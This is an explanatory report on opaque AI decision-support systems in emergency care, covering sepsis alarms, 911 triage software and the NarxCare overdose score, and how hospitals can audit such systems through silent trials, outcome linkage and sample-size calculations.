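# Black-box AI in emergency care: why hospitals cannot audit it, and what follows for safety and accountability

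## What are black-box AI systems, and what do emergency departments use them for?

A black-box AI system is one whose users can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the system gets from one to the other. The computation may be too complex for anyone to follow, the company that owns the model may keep its workings secret, or nobody may have stored a record of what happened. Emergency departments use AI systems to score the risk of sepsis, rank arriving patients, read scans and suggest diagnoses, and many of these systems are black boxes to their users. Most are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Hospitals commonly get them from a vendor, the company that supplies the system, whether or not it built the model.

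A hospital has good reason to audit such a system before relying on it, which means checking systematically how the system performs, for whom it fails and why. Opacity gets in the way of an audit, but a system that nobody can inspect may still work very well, and publishing a system's formula does not guarantee that it works well. Showing that a system performs badly therefore takes separate evidence from showing that the hospital cannot find out whether it does.

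Many AI products exist for emergency medicine, but few studies examine them in use. *Artificial intelligence to improve patient care in emergency medicine* (Franceschi, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues, 2025) reports 154 products, most of them for imaging. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of literature and includes the 23 studies of such systems in emergency departments that met its criteria. Of the 20 that reported an evaluation, eight tested a system live or prospectively, and seven relied only on old records.

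### From the emergency call to the ward

In this hypothetical example, a 74-year-old woman has fallen at home, and her daughter finds her feverish and confused. The AI systems used in her care are real, though a given hospital may run several of them, one or none.

In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti analyses every 911 medical call, according to Beekman (2026) in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Since December 2023 it has shown dispatchers a prompt when it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line, which can offer telemedicine or a clinic appointment instead of an immediate ambulance. Dispatchers may ignore the prompt. AI could also help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests, up to a quarter of which they miss during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Copenhagen's emergency service tried a model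 that estimated, for every second of a call, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found that the model's alerts did not significantly raise the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, put the share of 911 centres "using, piloting or evaluating" AI at 42%, from a survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering AI as well as those that run it on live calls.

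An ambulance crew may have to choose between hospitals. Franceschi and colleagues describe a South Korean platform that helps with this choice by combining patient data from the scene with bed occupancy and the availability of emergency surgery.

When the woman arrives, a triage nurse ranks her by urgency on a standard scale such as the Emergency Severity Index. An AI system may propose the rank or check it. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts chose KATE, a tool from the company Mednition, for seven of its emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. KATE works inside the hospital's electronic health record, helps nurses judge how ill a patient is, and flags early signs of sepsis.

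Triage scales sort patients by urgency, as *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* points out, while many triage models predict an outcome such as admission or death. The most urgent patients are not always the most likely to be admitted. A patient with a broken hip will almost certainly need a bed, but can wait longer than a patient with a severe allergic reaction, who needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day. A model can therefore predict admissions very well and still be a poor guide to who should be treated first.

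During the work-up, a sepsis alarm may monitor the woman's vital signs and laboratory results in the background. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) cites studies in which the risk of death rises by 4–7% with each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. The best-known alarms are made by Epic, whose electronic record many American hospitals use. Other software may analyse her electrocardiogram for signs of a heart attack, look for a fracture on her hip X-ray, or move her head scan up the radiologist's list because it shows a possible bleed.

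A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, may draft the doctor's note from a recording of the conversation, or suggest diagnoses when the doctor types in the findings. *The EM Physician's AI Stack* (2026), from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), lists documentation pilots next to sepsis alerts and radiology worklists among the AI already in the department. Franceschi and colleagues consider chatbots the AI tools that emergency doctors and students use most. For the decision to admit, some models predict whether a patient will need a bed or intensive care. Others forecast arrivals for the whole department. The Gemelli hospital in Rome built an arrivals model to plan doctors' shifts and inpatient beds.

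Much of this software is harder to check in an emergency department than almost anywhere else in the hospital. Staff often know little more about a new patient than an age, a complaint and one set of vital signs. They also see many patients. Saleem and colleagues put the total at about 155 million emergency department visits a year in the United States. Staff have minutes to decide, or seconds during a resuscitation. The doctor who acted on an alert may have finished a shift and gone home before the laboratory results come back.

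The outcome often becomes known even later, on a ward, in another hospital or at home. Blomberg and colleagues had to link emergency calls to a national registry to learn which ones had been cardiac arrests. Without such a link, a department can make the same mistake for years without noticing. Amiot and Potier (2025), two French emergency physicians, warn in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* that an unexplained "low priority" label can mean a longer wait and less attention. If the patient then leaves and falls ill elsewhere, the department's own records may not show that the label was wrong.

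### Complexity, secrecy and missing records

When people call an AI system opaque, they usually mean that it is too complex to follow. To judge how ill a patient with pneumonia is, a doctor can use a score called CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. If the woman in the example has pneumonia, she has two points before anyone draws blood. A doctor can add up the score mentally, notice when a patient does not fit its assumptions, and justify departing from it. Saleem and colleagues argue that machine learning prevents this. A model may combine hundreds of variables through many small decision trees, a computation too large for even an expert clinician to retrace at the bedside. The vendor's engineers can print out every number in the model and still understand little more about it. A post-hoc explanation,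 produced afterwards by a second method, can list the inputs that pushed a score up or down, but it does not recover the computation itself.

Secrecy can also make a black box out of a simple formula. Suppose a vendor sells a score as simple as CURB-65 but keeps the items and their weights secret, so the hospital sees only the result. If the hidden formula relies heavily on heart rate, and the woman takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, her score will be too low. A doctor who could read the formula might spot the problem, but one who sees only the score has no reason to suspect it. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum converted into a probability, yet the researchers who tested it described it as proprietary.

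Missing records can make an audit impossible even when the model is simple and its formula is public. To reconstruct what happened to one patient, an investigator needs the inputs as they stood at the time, the output, the version of the model and what the user did next. To judge the whole system, the investigator needs the same records for many patients, along with their outcomes. In the Copenhagen trial, the researchers stored the exact time of every alert, including those that dispatchers ignored and those that the trial hid from them, and then matched the calls to confirmed cardiac arrests. These records let them work out how many arrests the model caught, how many false alarms it raised and what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. They also knew that the system had processed only about three-quarters of the calls because of downtime.

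Beekman reported that Seattle's fire department, by comparison, had no figures to share on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers, and that the city did not track how long people sent to the nurse line then waited for an ambulance. A Corti press release credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether those callers were safe, and the city lacks the evidence to tell whether the prompts help or harm people.

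Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A contract or a law can force a vendor to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure does little when the model is too complex for anyone to follow. That problem calls for a simpler model. Neither step recovers a record that nobody kept, so storage has to start before the patient arrives.

### Auditing a system and explaining an output

An explanation gives the reasons for one output, for example that the sepsis alarm went off for a woman because of her temperature and fast breathing. An audit examines the system's behaviour over many patients, so it can reveal problems that no single explanation contains, such as the alarm missing most cases among people on dialysis. A hospital can establish this by counting, even if it cannot say why the alarm did not go off for any one of those patients.

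According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a trade-press report, a 2019 memo warned that AI on emergency calls could introduce bias by accent, disability and race, and Seattle's fire department had not addressed the warning when it began live use in 2023. An explanation of one prompt could list the words that triggered it, but not show whether callers with strong accents get worse advice than others. Finding that out requires comparing many calls from each group with what later happened to the callers. Amiot and Potier ask for regular audits of this kind across groups of patients. The experts in the Seattle report want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

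### How to read the numbers

An audit like this produces a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

If 40 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, an alarm with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% would flag 24 of the 40 (60%). It would also falsely flag about 163 of the other 960 (17%).

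| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alarm | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 24 divided by 187, or 13%. A nurse who answers every alarm will find sepsis about once in eight times, and 16 patients with sepsis will set off no alarm. A vendor could truthfully describe this system as correct for about 82% of patients (24 plus 797, out of 1,000), but a system that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 96%.

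PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, as might happen on a ward for the very ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true alarms and 136 false ones, a PPV of 47%. Franceschi and colleagues cite a study of emergency X-rays in which fracture-reading software had a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 97.6%. If we assume that three in ten of those X-rays showed a fracture, about 94% of the software's flags would be right. The cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen had almost the same specificity, 97.4%, and a sensitivity of 85.0%, but only 0.7% of the calls concerned an arrest, and the model's PPV was 17.8%.

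The remaining measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.63 means that the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score in 63% of such pairs. Press reports have wrongly described this as the model catching 63% of cases.

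The number of cases an alarm catches depends on its threshold, the score at which it goes off, and the AUROC does not refer to any particular threshold. With a low enough threshold, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 can catch nine in ten patients with sepsis, but it will also flag most of the patients who do not have it. If the threshold is high, the model will raise few alarms and miss most cases. A hospital that learns only the AUROC from a vendor cannot work out how many alarms its nurses will face on a shift, or how many patients with sepsis the model will miss.

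## Why can a hospital not look inside a system it has bought?

A hospital that buys an AI system usually gets a licence to use it, while the vendor keeps the model. How much the hospital can see depends on the vendor, the contract and the hospital's own records. Several obstacles can hinder an audit, and removing one may leave the others in place.

### What each obstacle hides

If a hospital finds that its sepsis alarm misses patients on dialysis, it needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, to explain why. The alarm may rely heavily on fever, for instance, which infected dialysis patients often don't have. If the vendor also keeps the training data secret, the hospital cannot check whether the data included any dialysis patients.

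Some systems run on the vendor's servers. The hospital's record software sends out the patient's data and receives a score, so the hospital's engineers have no copy of the model to examine. Unless the vendor lets them, they cannot resubmit an old case or change one input at a time to see how the score changes. They also cannot see how the data is processed before it reaches the model. If a temperature arrives in Fahrenheit and the software treats it as Celsius, the score will be wrong even if the model is sound. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about filters that block or change a system's inputs or outputs. Someone who sees only the final output cannot test the filters and the model separately, and so cannot tell which to repair.

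A contract can prevent checks that are technically possible. A confidentiality clause may allow hospital staff to read the vendor's documentation but forbid them to show it to an outside statistician. A ban on publishing test results stops a hospital that finds a fault from warning others with the same system. Each hospital then has to guess whether a poor result comes from its own patients and data or would also occur at other hospitals. Hospitals rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to say how common such clauses are.

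The vendor may also not disclose what the model predicts. A developer has to choose a recorded event, the target outcome, to stand for the condition doctors care about. For sepsis, this might be a billing code, a set of laboratory criteria or a doctor's order for antibiotics. If the developer chose the antibiotic order, a high score partly means that doctors tend to give antibiotics to patients like this one. If the model's inputs include a test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, the alarm may add little to what the doctor already thinks. A hospital that knows neither the inputs nor the target outcome cannot tell what the score measures.

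Vendors update their models, sometimes without changing the name, and a vendor or hospital may re-tune a model for local patients. A test from last year may therefore cover a model no longer in use, and a study from another city may cover one with different settings. Without version numbers and dates, the hospital cannot tell whether published evidence applies to the system it uses.

The hospital's own software can also discard information that an audit needs. An alarm may recalculate its score every few minutes while the record keeps only the latest value. By the time laboratory results confirm that the 74-year-old woman has sepsis, the record no longer contains the score the nurse saw on arrival. The hospital then cannot tell whether the alarm failed to go off or went off and nobody acted.

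### What an auditor can establish with different kinds of access

An auditor who can see only a system's outputs can still compare its scores with what later happened to patients and calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, for all patients or for one group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access in AI auditing, treats access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about how the actual system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that such testing is useful but stress its limits. A system can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to choose which to test. Tests can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule out others.

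Documentation helps the auditor choose what to test. If it shows that the developer trained an alarm on few people over 80, the hospital knows to test the alarm on its oldest patients. The developer's internal test results are especially useful because the auditor can concentrate on what those tests left out. A short summary sheet is much less informative than full records of training and testing, and with either one the auditor still has to trust that it matches the running system.

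With the weights, an auditor can compute any score and see exactly how it would change with a different input. For a logistic regression, the weights and a description of how to prepare the inputs are the whole model. A neural network is still hard to follow, but an auditor who has its weights can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Casper and colleagues draw much of their evidence for the value of such searches from image and language models, so it applies more directly to a chatbot that suggests diagnoses than to a simple sepsis score. They also describe a compromise in which auditors run these analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model.

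A hospital needs the training data and development records to find out whose records the model was trained on, how the developer defined the target outcome, which patients the developer excluded and whether it tested the model fairly. The hospital cannot learn this from the model's weights.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the system is right on the hospital's patients, and for which groups | Why it fails, and how it treats kinds of patients not in the test |
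| Outputs and documentation | Whether the stated inputs, outcome and training population suit the hospital | Whether the documentation is complete and matches the running version |
| Weights | How each input affects the score, at least in a simple model | Which patients the developer used, and whether the target outcome was sound |
| Training data and development records | Whether the developer's choices and tests were sound | How well the system works on the hospital's own patients |

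### The NarxCare overdose score

American states run databases called prescription drug monitoring programs, which record the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, from the company Bamboo Health, turns a patient's records in these databases into scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*.

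An emergency doctor considering an opioid for the woman's injured hip may see several NarxCare scores beside her vital signs. Three, the Narx Scores, summarise her use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. Another, the Overdose Risk Score (ORS), runs from 000 to 999 and reflects how closely she resembles people who died of an unintentional overdose. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) states that the ORS is not intended to support time-critical decisions, which make up much of an emergency department's work.

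Outsiders learned only gradually how the ORS works. In March 2022 the California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022) wrote to the state's monitoring program to ask about the score's components. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview*, dated September 2023, describes a logistic regression with nine inputs. The patient's total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, at about 25–30%. Other inputs include the numbers of pharmacies and prescribers and the dose of sedatives. The developers trained the model on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of an overdose between 2013 and 2016, and on 500,000 who took controlled drugs but did not die of an overdose. The overview ranks the inputs but omits the coefficients needed to compute a patient's score.

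Even this limited disclosure is useful to a doctor. The dose total includes buprenorphine and other medicines for opioid addiction, so getting treatment can raise a patient's score. Bamboo Health warns doctors to check for this. The newer version of the ORS, described in the 2024 manual, appears on the screen under the same name as the older one. It has ten inputs, and a history of addiction treatment has the largest weight, at 30%.

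The company has published how it calculates the Narx Scores, with a worked example. The software ranks the patient's doses, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions against those of other patients in the state, then takes a weighted average of the rankings. Each state has its own reference population, so the same prescriptions can produce different scores in different states.

The 2023 overview reports unfavorable results for the older ORS. In the state that supplied the training data, its sensitivity was 57% and its specificity 81%. Bamboo Health then tested it in a second state on about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not, using data from 2017 to 2023. There the score flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who did not (a specificity of 41%), which is little better than chance. The company points to the small sample and to the growing role of illicit opioids,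 which monitoring programs do not record. It encourages users to ask about the newer version.

The overview also gives a PPV (which it calls precision) of 75% for the original state. A doctor could take this to mean that three in four flagged patients will die of an overdose. The figure agrees with the published sensitivity and specificity only if half of the patients tested had died, but the training data had about one death per hundred survivors. At that ratio, with 100 deaths and 10,000 survivors, the score would correctly flag 57 people and wrongly flag 1,900, a PPV of about 3%.

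An outside attempt to rebuild the score met the same problem. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) worked from a copy of the overview on an Idaho state website. They reconstructed as many of the published inputs as their data allowed, using California's monitoring records and national insurance claims, and trained several kinds of model on them. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against the company's 0.75. The researchers could not determine why, but suggested undisclosed inputs, undocumented data processing, or leakage, an error in which information about the outcome gets into the training inputs.

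The mix of patients could explain much of the gap. About 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome the researchers were predicting, while the claims data had about one such patient for every eight without it. At those rates, Bamboo Health's own sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 0.03 in the California data and 0.27 in the claims data. Wang and colleagues were also predicting addiction treatment and diagnoses of opioid-related harm, not overdose deaths. They do not claim that the company's scores are wrong. Their results are weak evidence that the ORS performs badly, and better evidence that its published description has too little detail for outsiders to find out whether it does.

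The figures for the newer version are hard to check too. For the second state, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%, along with rounded counts of patients in each range of scores. Of the 400 people who died, 300 (75%) scored 300 or more, but so did about 20,000 of the 31,200 who did not die, so a cut-off of 300 would give a specificity of only 36%. Both published figures could hold only if the cut-off fell between 300 and 399, with nearly all the deaths in that range above it and nearly 90% of the survivors in that range below it. The company may have calculated the figures on a different sample, or made a mistake. The manual gives no cut-off, so checking the figures would require the patient-level data.

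Development records could also explain why male gender accounts for 16% of the newer model's weighting, even though the company says it matched the people who died to survivors by age and gender. Matching gives both groups the same proportion of men, so gender alone cannot distinguish them. Gender may have gained its weight through links with other inputs, or the company may have changed the method without updating the description.

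Outsiders have had more success with questions that need only the scores. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* notes that few such systems have been validated, but researchers with no ties to Bamboo Health tested the Narx Scores on 1,523 people who were collecting opioids from 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. According to Bamboo Health's announcement, *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022), they compared the scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use and found them useful as a first screen. In the same announcement, the company's president took this as confirmation that NarxCare helps to assess the risk of overdose death, although the questionnaire does not measure that risk.

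*Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* took the ORS at admission from hospital records and compared it with how patients fared after knee replacement. This was possible because the hospital had stored the scores. Stored scores can still mislead an auditor who lacks the documentation. According to the 2024 manual, the newer ORS appears as "OOO" (three letters) when data are missing and as "000" (three zeros) when a patient is at the bottom of the scale.

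Bamboo Health rejects the description of NarxCare as a black box and says it gives clients comprehensive information, including the inputs and their weighting. But *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the *California Law Review*, claims that the company concedes using health records, court records and histories of sexual trauma. The company denies that NarxCare has ever contained such data, and its published lists of inputs include none. An auditor with access to the data feeds could settle the dispute quickly.

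Bamboo Health has also changed how it describes the scores. Its 2022 leaflet, *NarxCare*, advertised "predictive risk scores", but the company now says the ORS does not predict whether anyone will die of an overdose. The wording may matter legally because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers software that gives a risk score for a disease to be a medical device.

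In May 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device and start a recall. It argued that the software was depriving many patients of opioids and other controlled drugs, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The petitioners also argued that NarxCare should count as a medical device because of how it helps doctors decide who gets painkillers, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The FDA rejected the petition that July, saying it could not take enforcement action through a citizen petition but would investigate, Inside Health Policy reported.

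A second petition came in March 2025 from the Doctor Patient Forum, a Rhode Island group for people with chronic pain. It asked the FDA to classify and regulate the score as a device, according to Citeline's *US FDA Should Regulate ‘Dangerous’ Prescription Software Platform As A Medical Device*. The agency's list, *CDRH Petitions*, shows no response, but its latest entries date from the same month. The FDA also invited comments, due by 13 August 2026, on the safety of software that the law does not define as a device, including some decision support, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

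### The vendors' reasons for secrecy

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument holds when a hospital only wants to know how many cases of sepsis an alarm misses, which it can learn by comparing alerts with diagnoses but not by reading code. The argument fails when the hospital needs to know why the alarm misses those cases, or whether the vendor calculated its own figures correctly.

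Vendors also want to protect their trade secrets, since a competitor who obtained a model's weights could copy years of work. A confidentiality agreement deals with this fairly well. Financial auditors routinely see their clients' secrets under such agreements, backed by professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. A vendor that is still worried can have auditors work on its premises. If the agreement also covers the audit's results, however, the auditor cannot warn other hospitals. Vendors can protect the weights without keeping the results secret, because knowing that an alarm misses 40% of cases does not help a competitor copy it.

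Patient privacy is a stronger reason to withhold training data, because the data are people's medical records and an auditor's promise of confidentiality does not by itself give the vendor the right to share them. Even summary counts can be sensitive when groups are small, which is why Bamboo Health rounded its figures for the second state. But auditors can often work without seeing the records. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors can write their analysis using mock data and have the developer run it on the real data. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the weights of a model like the ORS, because ten coefficients reveal practically nothing about any one of half a million people.

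With some AI systems, a leak could also endanger the public by making misuse easier. This risk is greater for a general-purpose language model than for a sepsis score, which gives a thief no dangerous ability. Confidentiality agreements deter deliberate leaks but not break-ins, so a vendor may prefer to give auditors remote access. Casper and colleagues warn that even with remote access, some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, and they regard access that is both thorough and secure as an open research problem.

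A vendor may argue that people will game a score if they know how it works. Some patients might fill all their prescriptions at one pharmacy to lower an overdose score, although they can't adjust their white blood cell count to change a sepsis score. But an auditor could see the formula under a confidentiality agreement without revealing it to patients, and NarxCare's inputs are already public. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can also game a test if they know the cases in advance, by changing the system's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor therefore has reason to keep the test cases secret from the vendor.

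Buyers can also misread technical detail. Bamboo Health lists a pattern of chronic opioid use among the inputs to the newer ORS and marks it as a "negative association". A doctor might conclude that long-term opioid use protects against overdose. In a regression, a negative weight means only that the score falls when that input is present and all the others stay the same. A statistician under a confidentiality agreement could explain this to the hospital, which is a better safeguard than withholding the list. More secrecy would not have prevented a doctor from misreading the 75% precision of the older ORS, because Bamboo Health chose to publish that figure. Readers can correct that misreading only because the company also published the sensitivity, specificity and patient numbers.

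## What can a hospital find out by testing a system from the outside?

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general AI audit framework into a method that hospitals can follow. Hospital staff can do most of the audit with only the system's outputs and the patients' records. Liu and colleagues think an auditor who can submit new cases and read the results gets most of the benefit of having the code and weights. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic, because nobody can try every input.

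### Running the test, step by step

The hospital starts by writing down what the system is for and what counts as a correct result. "Detects sepsis" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the alarm flags adult emergency patients at least an hour before they meet a stated set of sepsis criteria, so that a nurse can call a doctor. Staff should also list the errors they fear most before they see any results. Liu and colleagues rate each possible error by how severe and how frequent it would be and use the combined rating to decide what to test first, but they warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

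The next step is a silent trial, in which the system scores live patients but the staff treating them do not see the output. Testing on old records is quicker, but live data can differ from old data in ways nobody has noticed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that reads kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on old images held back from training but fell to 0.50 on new patients, and the model flagged every kidney. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the failure did not affect any child's care.

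Other hospitals now run similar trials. In the first half of 2024, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services, and the software stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.

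The hospital then has to link every score to an outcome, including scores that set off no alert. Those scores include the missed cases, so a hospital that reviews only its alerts can calculate PPV but not sensitivity. Some outcomes take months to appear. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) combined X-ray reports with later scans and surgical records, and followed patients for at least six months, to establish which hips in their test were broken.

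Once scores and outcomes are linked, the hospital can compare the sensitivity, PPV and number of alerts per shift at each threshold without interrupting staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model while it ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals. They used a threshold of 25 out of 100, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Their figures imply that the model would have flagged about 4,480 of 31,951 hospital visits over 77 days. That is about 58 visits a day across the three hospitals, wards included, of which about eight involved sepsis. A hospital without the staff to answer that many alerts needs a higher threshold, which will miss more cases. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of patients and check it on another, because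 a threshold usually looks best on the data used to pick it.

The same data allow the hospital to compare groups of patients. In *FairLens*, Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a tool for this on a model that predicts a patient's next diagnoses, standing in for a vendor's product. They first compared its overall performance with the published figure. The developers had reported that 64% of the correct diagnoses appeared among the model's first ten guesses, but only 48% did for the local test patients. The researchers had retrained the model themselves, so the gap illustrates the check and is not evidence of a faulty product. They then split the patients by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance into 432 overlapping groups and ranked the groups by how far the predicted diagnoses differed from the real ones.

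The worst result was for a group of 16 young Black men on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The model predicted mood disorders too often for them and schizophrenia too rarely. But results varied most among the smallest groups, as they would by chance alone. Two or three unusual patients can change the result for a group of 16, and some of the 432 groups will look bad by chance. A hospital should check such a finding on new patients before relying on it.

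Clinicians should also read through the individual failures, because some patterns don't correspond to any field in a database. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain and 0.77 among those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and worse on the others, for whom an emergency department needs it. To find this difference, someone had to go through the images and mark which ones showed a drain.

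If the vendor lets the hospital submit its own cases, staff can also change one input at a time and see whether the output changes. If the score changes when they alter something irrelevant to the illness, that suggests a fault. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who misled a COVID-19 model by altering the left and right markers on chest X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders. An auditor can test a chatbot the same way, by changing one detail in a patient's description.

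The Toronto team changed its model's inputs to find out why the model had failed. The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, so the researchers built a version that took account of age and side, but it did no better. Setting every patient's age to zero raised the AUROC only to 0.57, and blanking the side raised it only to 0.54. The researchers then noticed that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The ultrasound images would have looked normal to a doctor, who would have had no reason to check the file format.

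The hospital has to repeat the test after every update. It can keep a fixed set of old cases and resubmit them at intervals. If the same inputs produce different scores, something in the system has changed, whether or not the vendor announced it. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital will switch the system off.

### How many patients a test takes

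Suppose a hospital expects its sepsis alarm to have a sensitivity near 60% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. The number of patients with sepsis it needs is

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

Here 0.6 and 0.4 are the expected shares of caught and missed cases, 0.05 is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. If 2% of visits involve sepsis, the hospital needs records from about 18,450 visits to find 369 cases. To measure sensitivity with the same margin of error in a group that makes up 15% of patients and has sepsis just as often, it needs records from about 123,000 visits.

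| Margin of error | Patients with sepsis | Visits, all patients | Visits, for a group of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 93 | 4,650 | 31,000 |
| 5 points | 369 | 18,450 | 123,000 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | 51,250 | about 341,700 |

A department with 60,000 visits a year would need less than four months to reach 18,450 visits, but just over two years to reach 123,000. By then the vendor may have replaced the model. Hospitals that run the same version with the same settings can pool their results and finish sooner, if their contracts allow it.

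PPV takes far less time to measure, because every flagged patient counts towards it. If PPV is near 13%, 174 flagged patients are enough to measure it to within 5 percentage points. The alarm in the earlier example flagged 187 of 1,000 patients, so the hospital would need about 930 visits. It can learn within weeks what share of its alerts are false, but may still know little about how many patients the alarm misses.

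As a shortcut, a hospital can run confirmed cases from past years through the system. This gives a sensitivity quickly, as long as the old data match the live data. It does not give a usable positive predictive value, because the hospital has chosen what proportion of the test patients are ill. Bamboo Health apparently did the same when it tested its overdose score.

A smaller study can measure a system's overall sensitivity well but leave differences between patient groups uncertain. The study by Tuttle and colleagues included 1,049 cases of sepsis, enough to measure the overall sensitivity of 62% to within about 3 points. Only 77 of those cases were in Black patients, for whom the sensitivity was 59.7%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The study describes performance as similar across racial groups, but it included too few Black patients with sepsis to rule out a ten-point gap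 between Black and white patients. The difference by age was large enough to detect even with few cases among the youngest patients. The model caught 35% of the 54 cases in patients under 34 and 67% of the 550 cases in patients over 69.

Many published tests do not include a calculation of how many patients they need. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of eye-imaging systems, and 22% of them included one.

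### Why honest tests of the same system disagree

Two careful teams can test the same alarm and report very different results. One reason is that they may define sepsis differently. Tuttle and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's score on a short checklist of breathing, blood pressure and alertness had risen by at least two points. Another team might use billing codes, which include some patients who never met those criteria and leave out others who did.

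In the earlier example, the alarm caught 24 of 40 patients with sepsis. A broader definition of sepsis might add 40 milder cases, 12 of which had also triggered the alarm. Its sensitivity would then fall from 60% to 45% and its PPV would rise from 13% to 19%, even though the alerts were the same.

For X-rays, a hospital can check the software against what the radiologist reported or against what doctors learned later. Some hip fractures are too subtle for a doctor to be sure of on the first X-ray. If a hospital takes the radiologist's first report as the truth, software that finds a fracture the radiologist missed will appear to have raised a false alarm.

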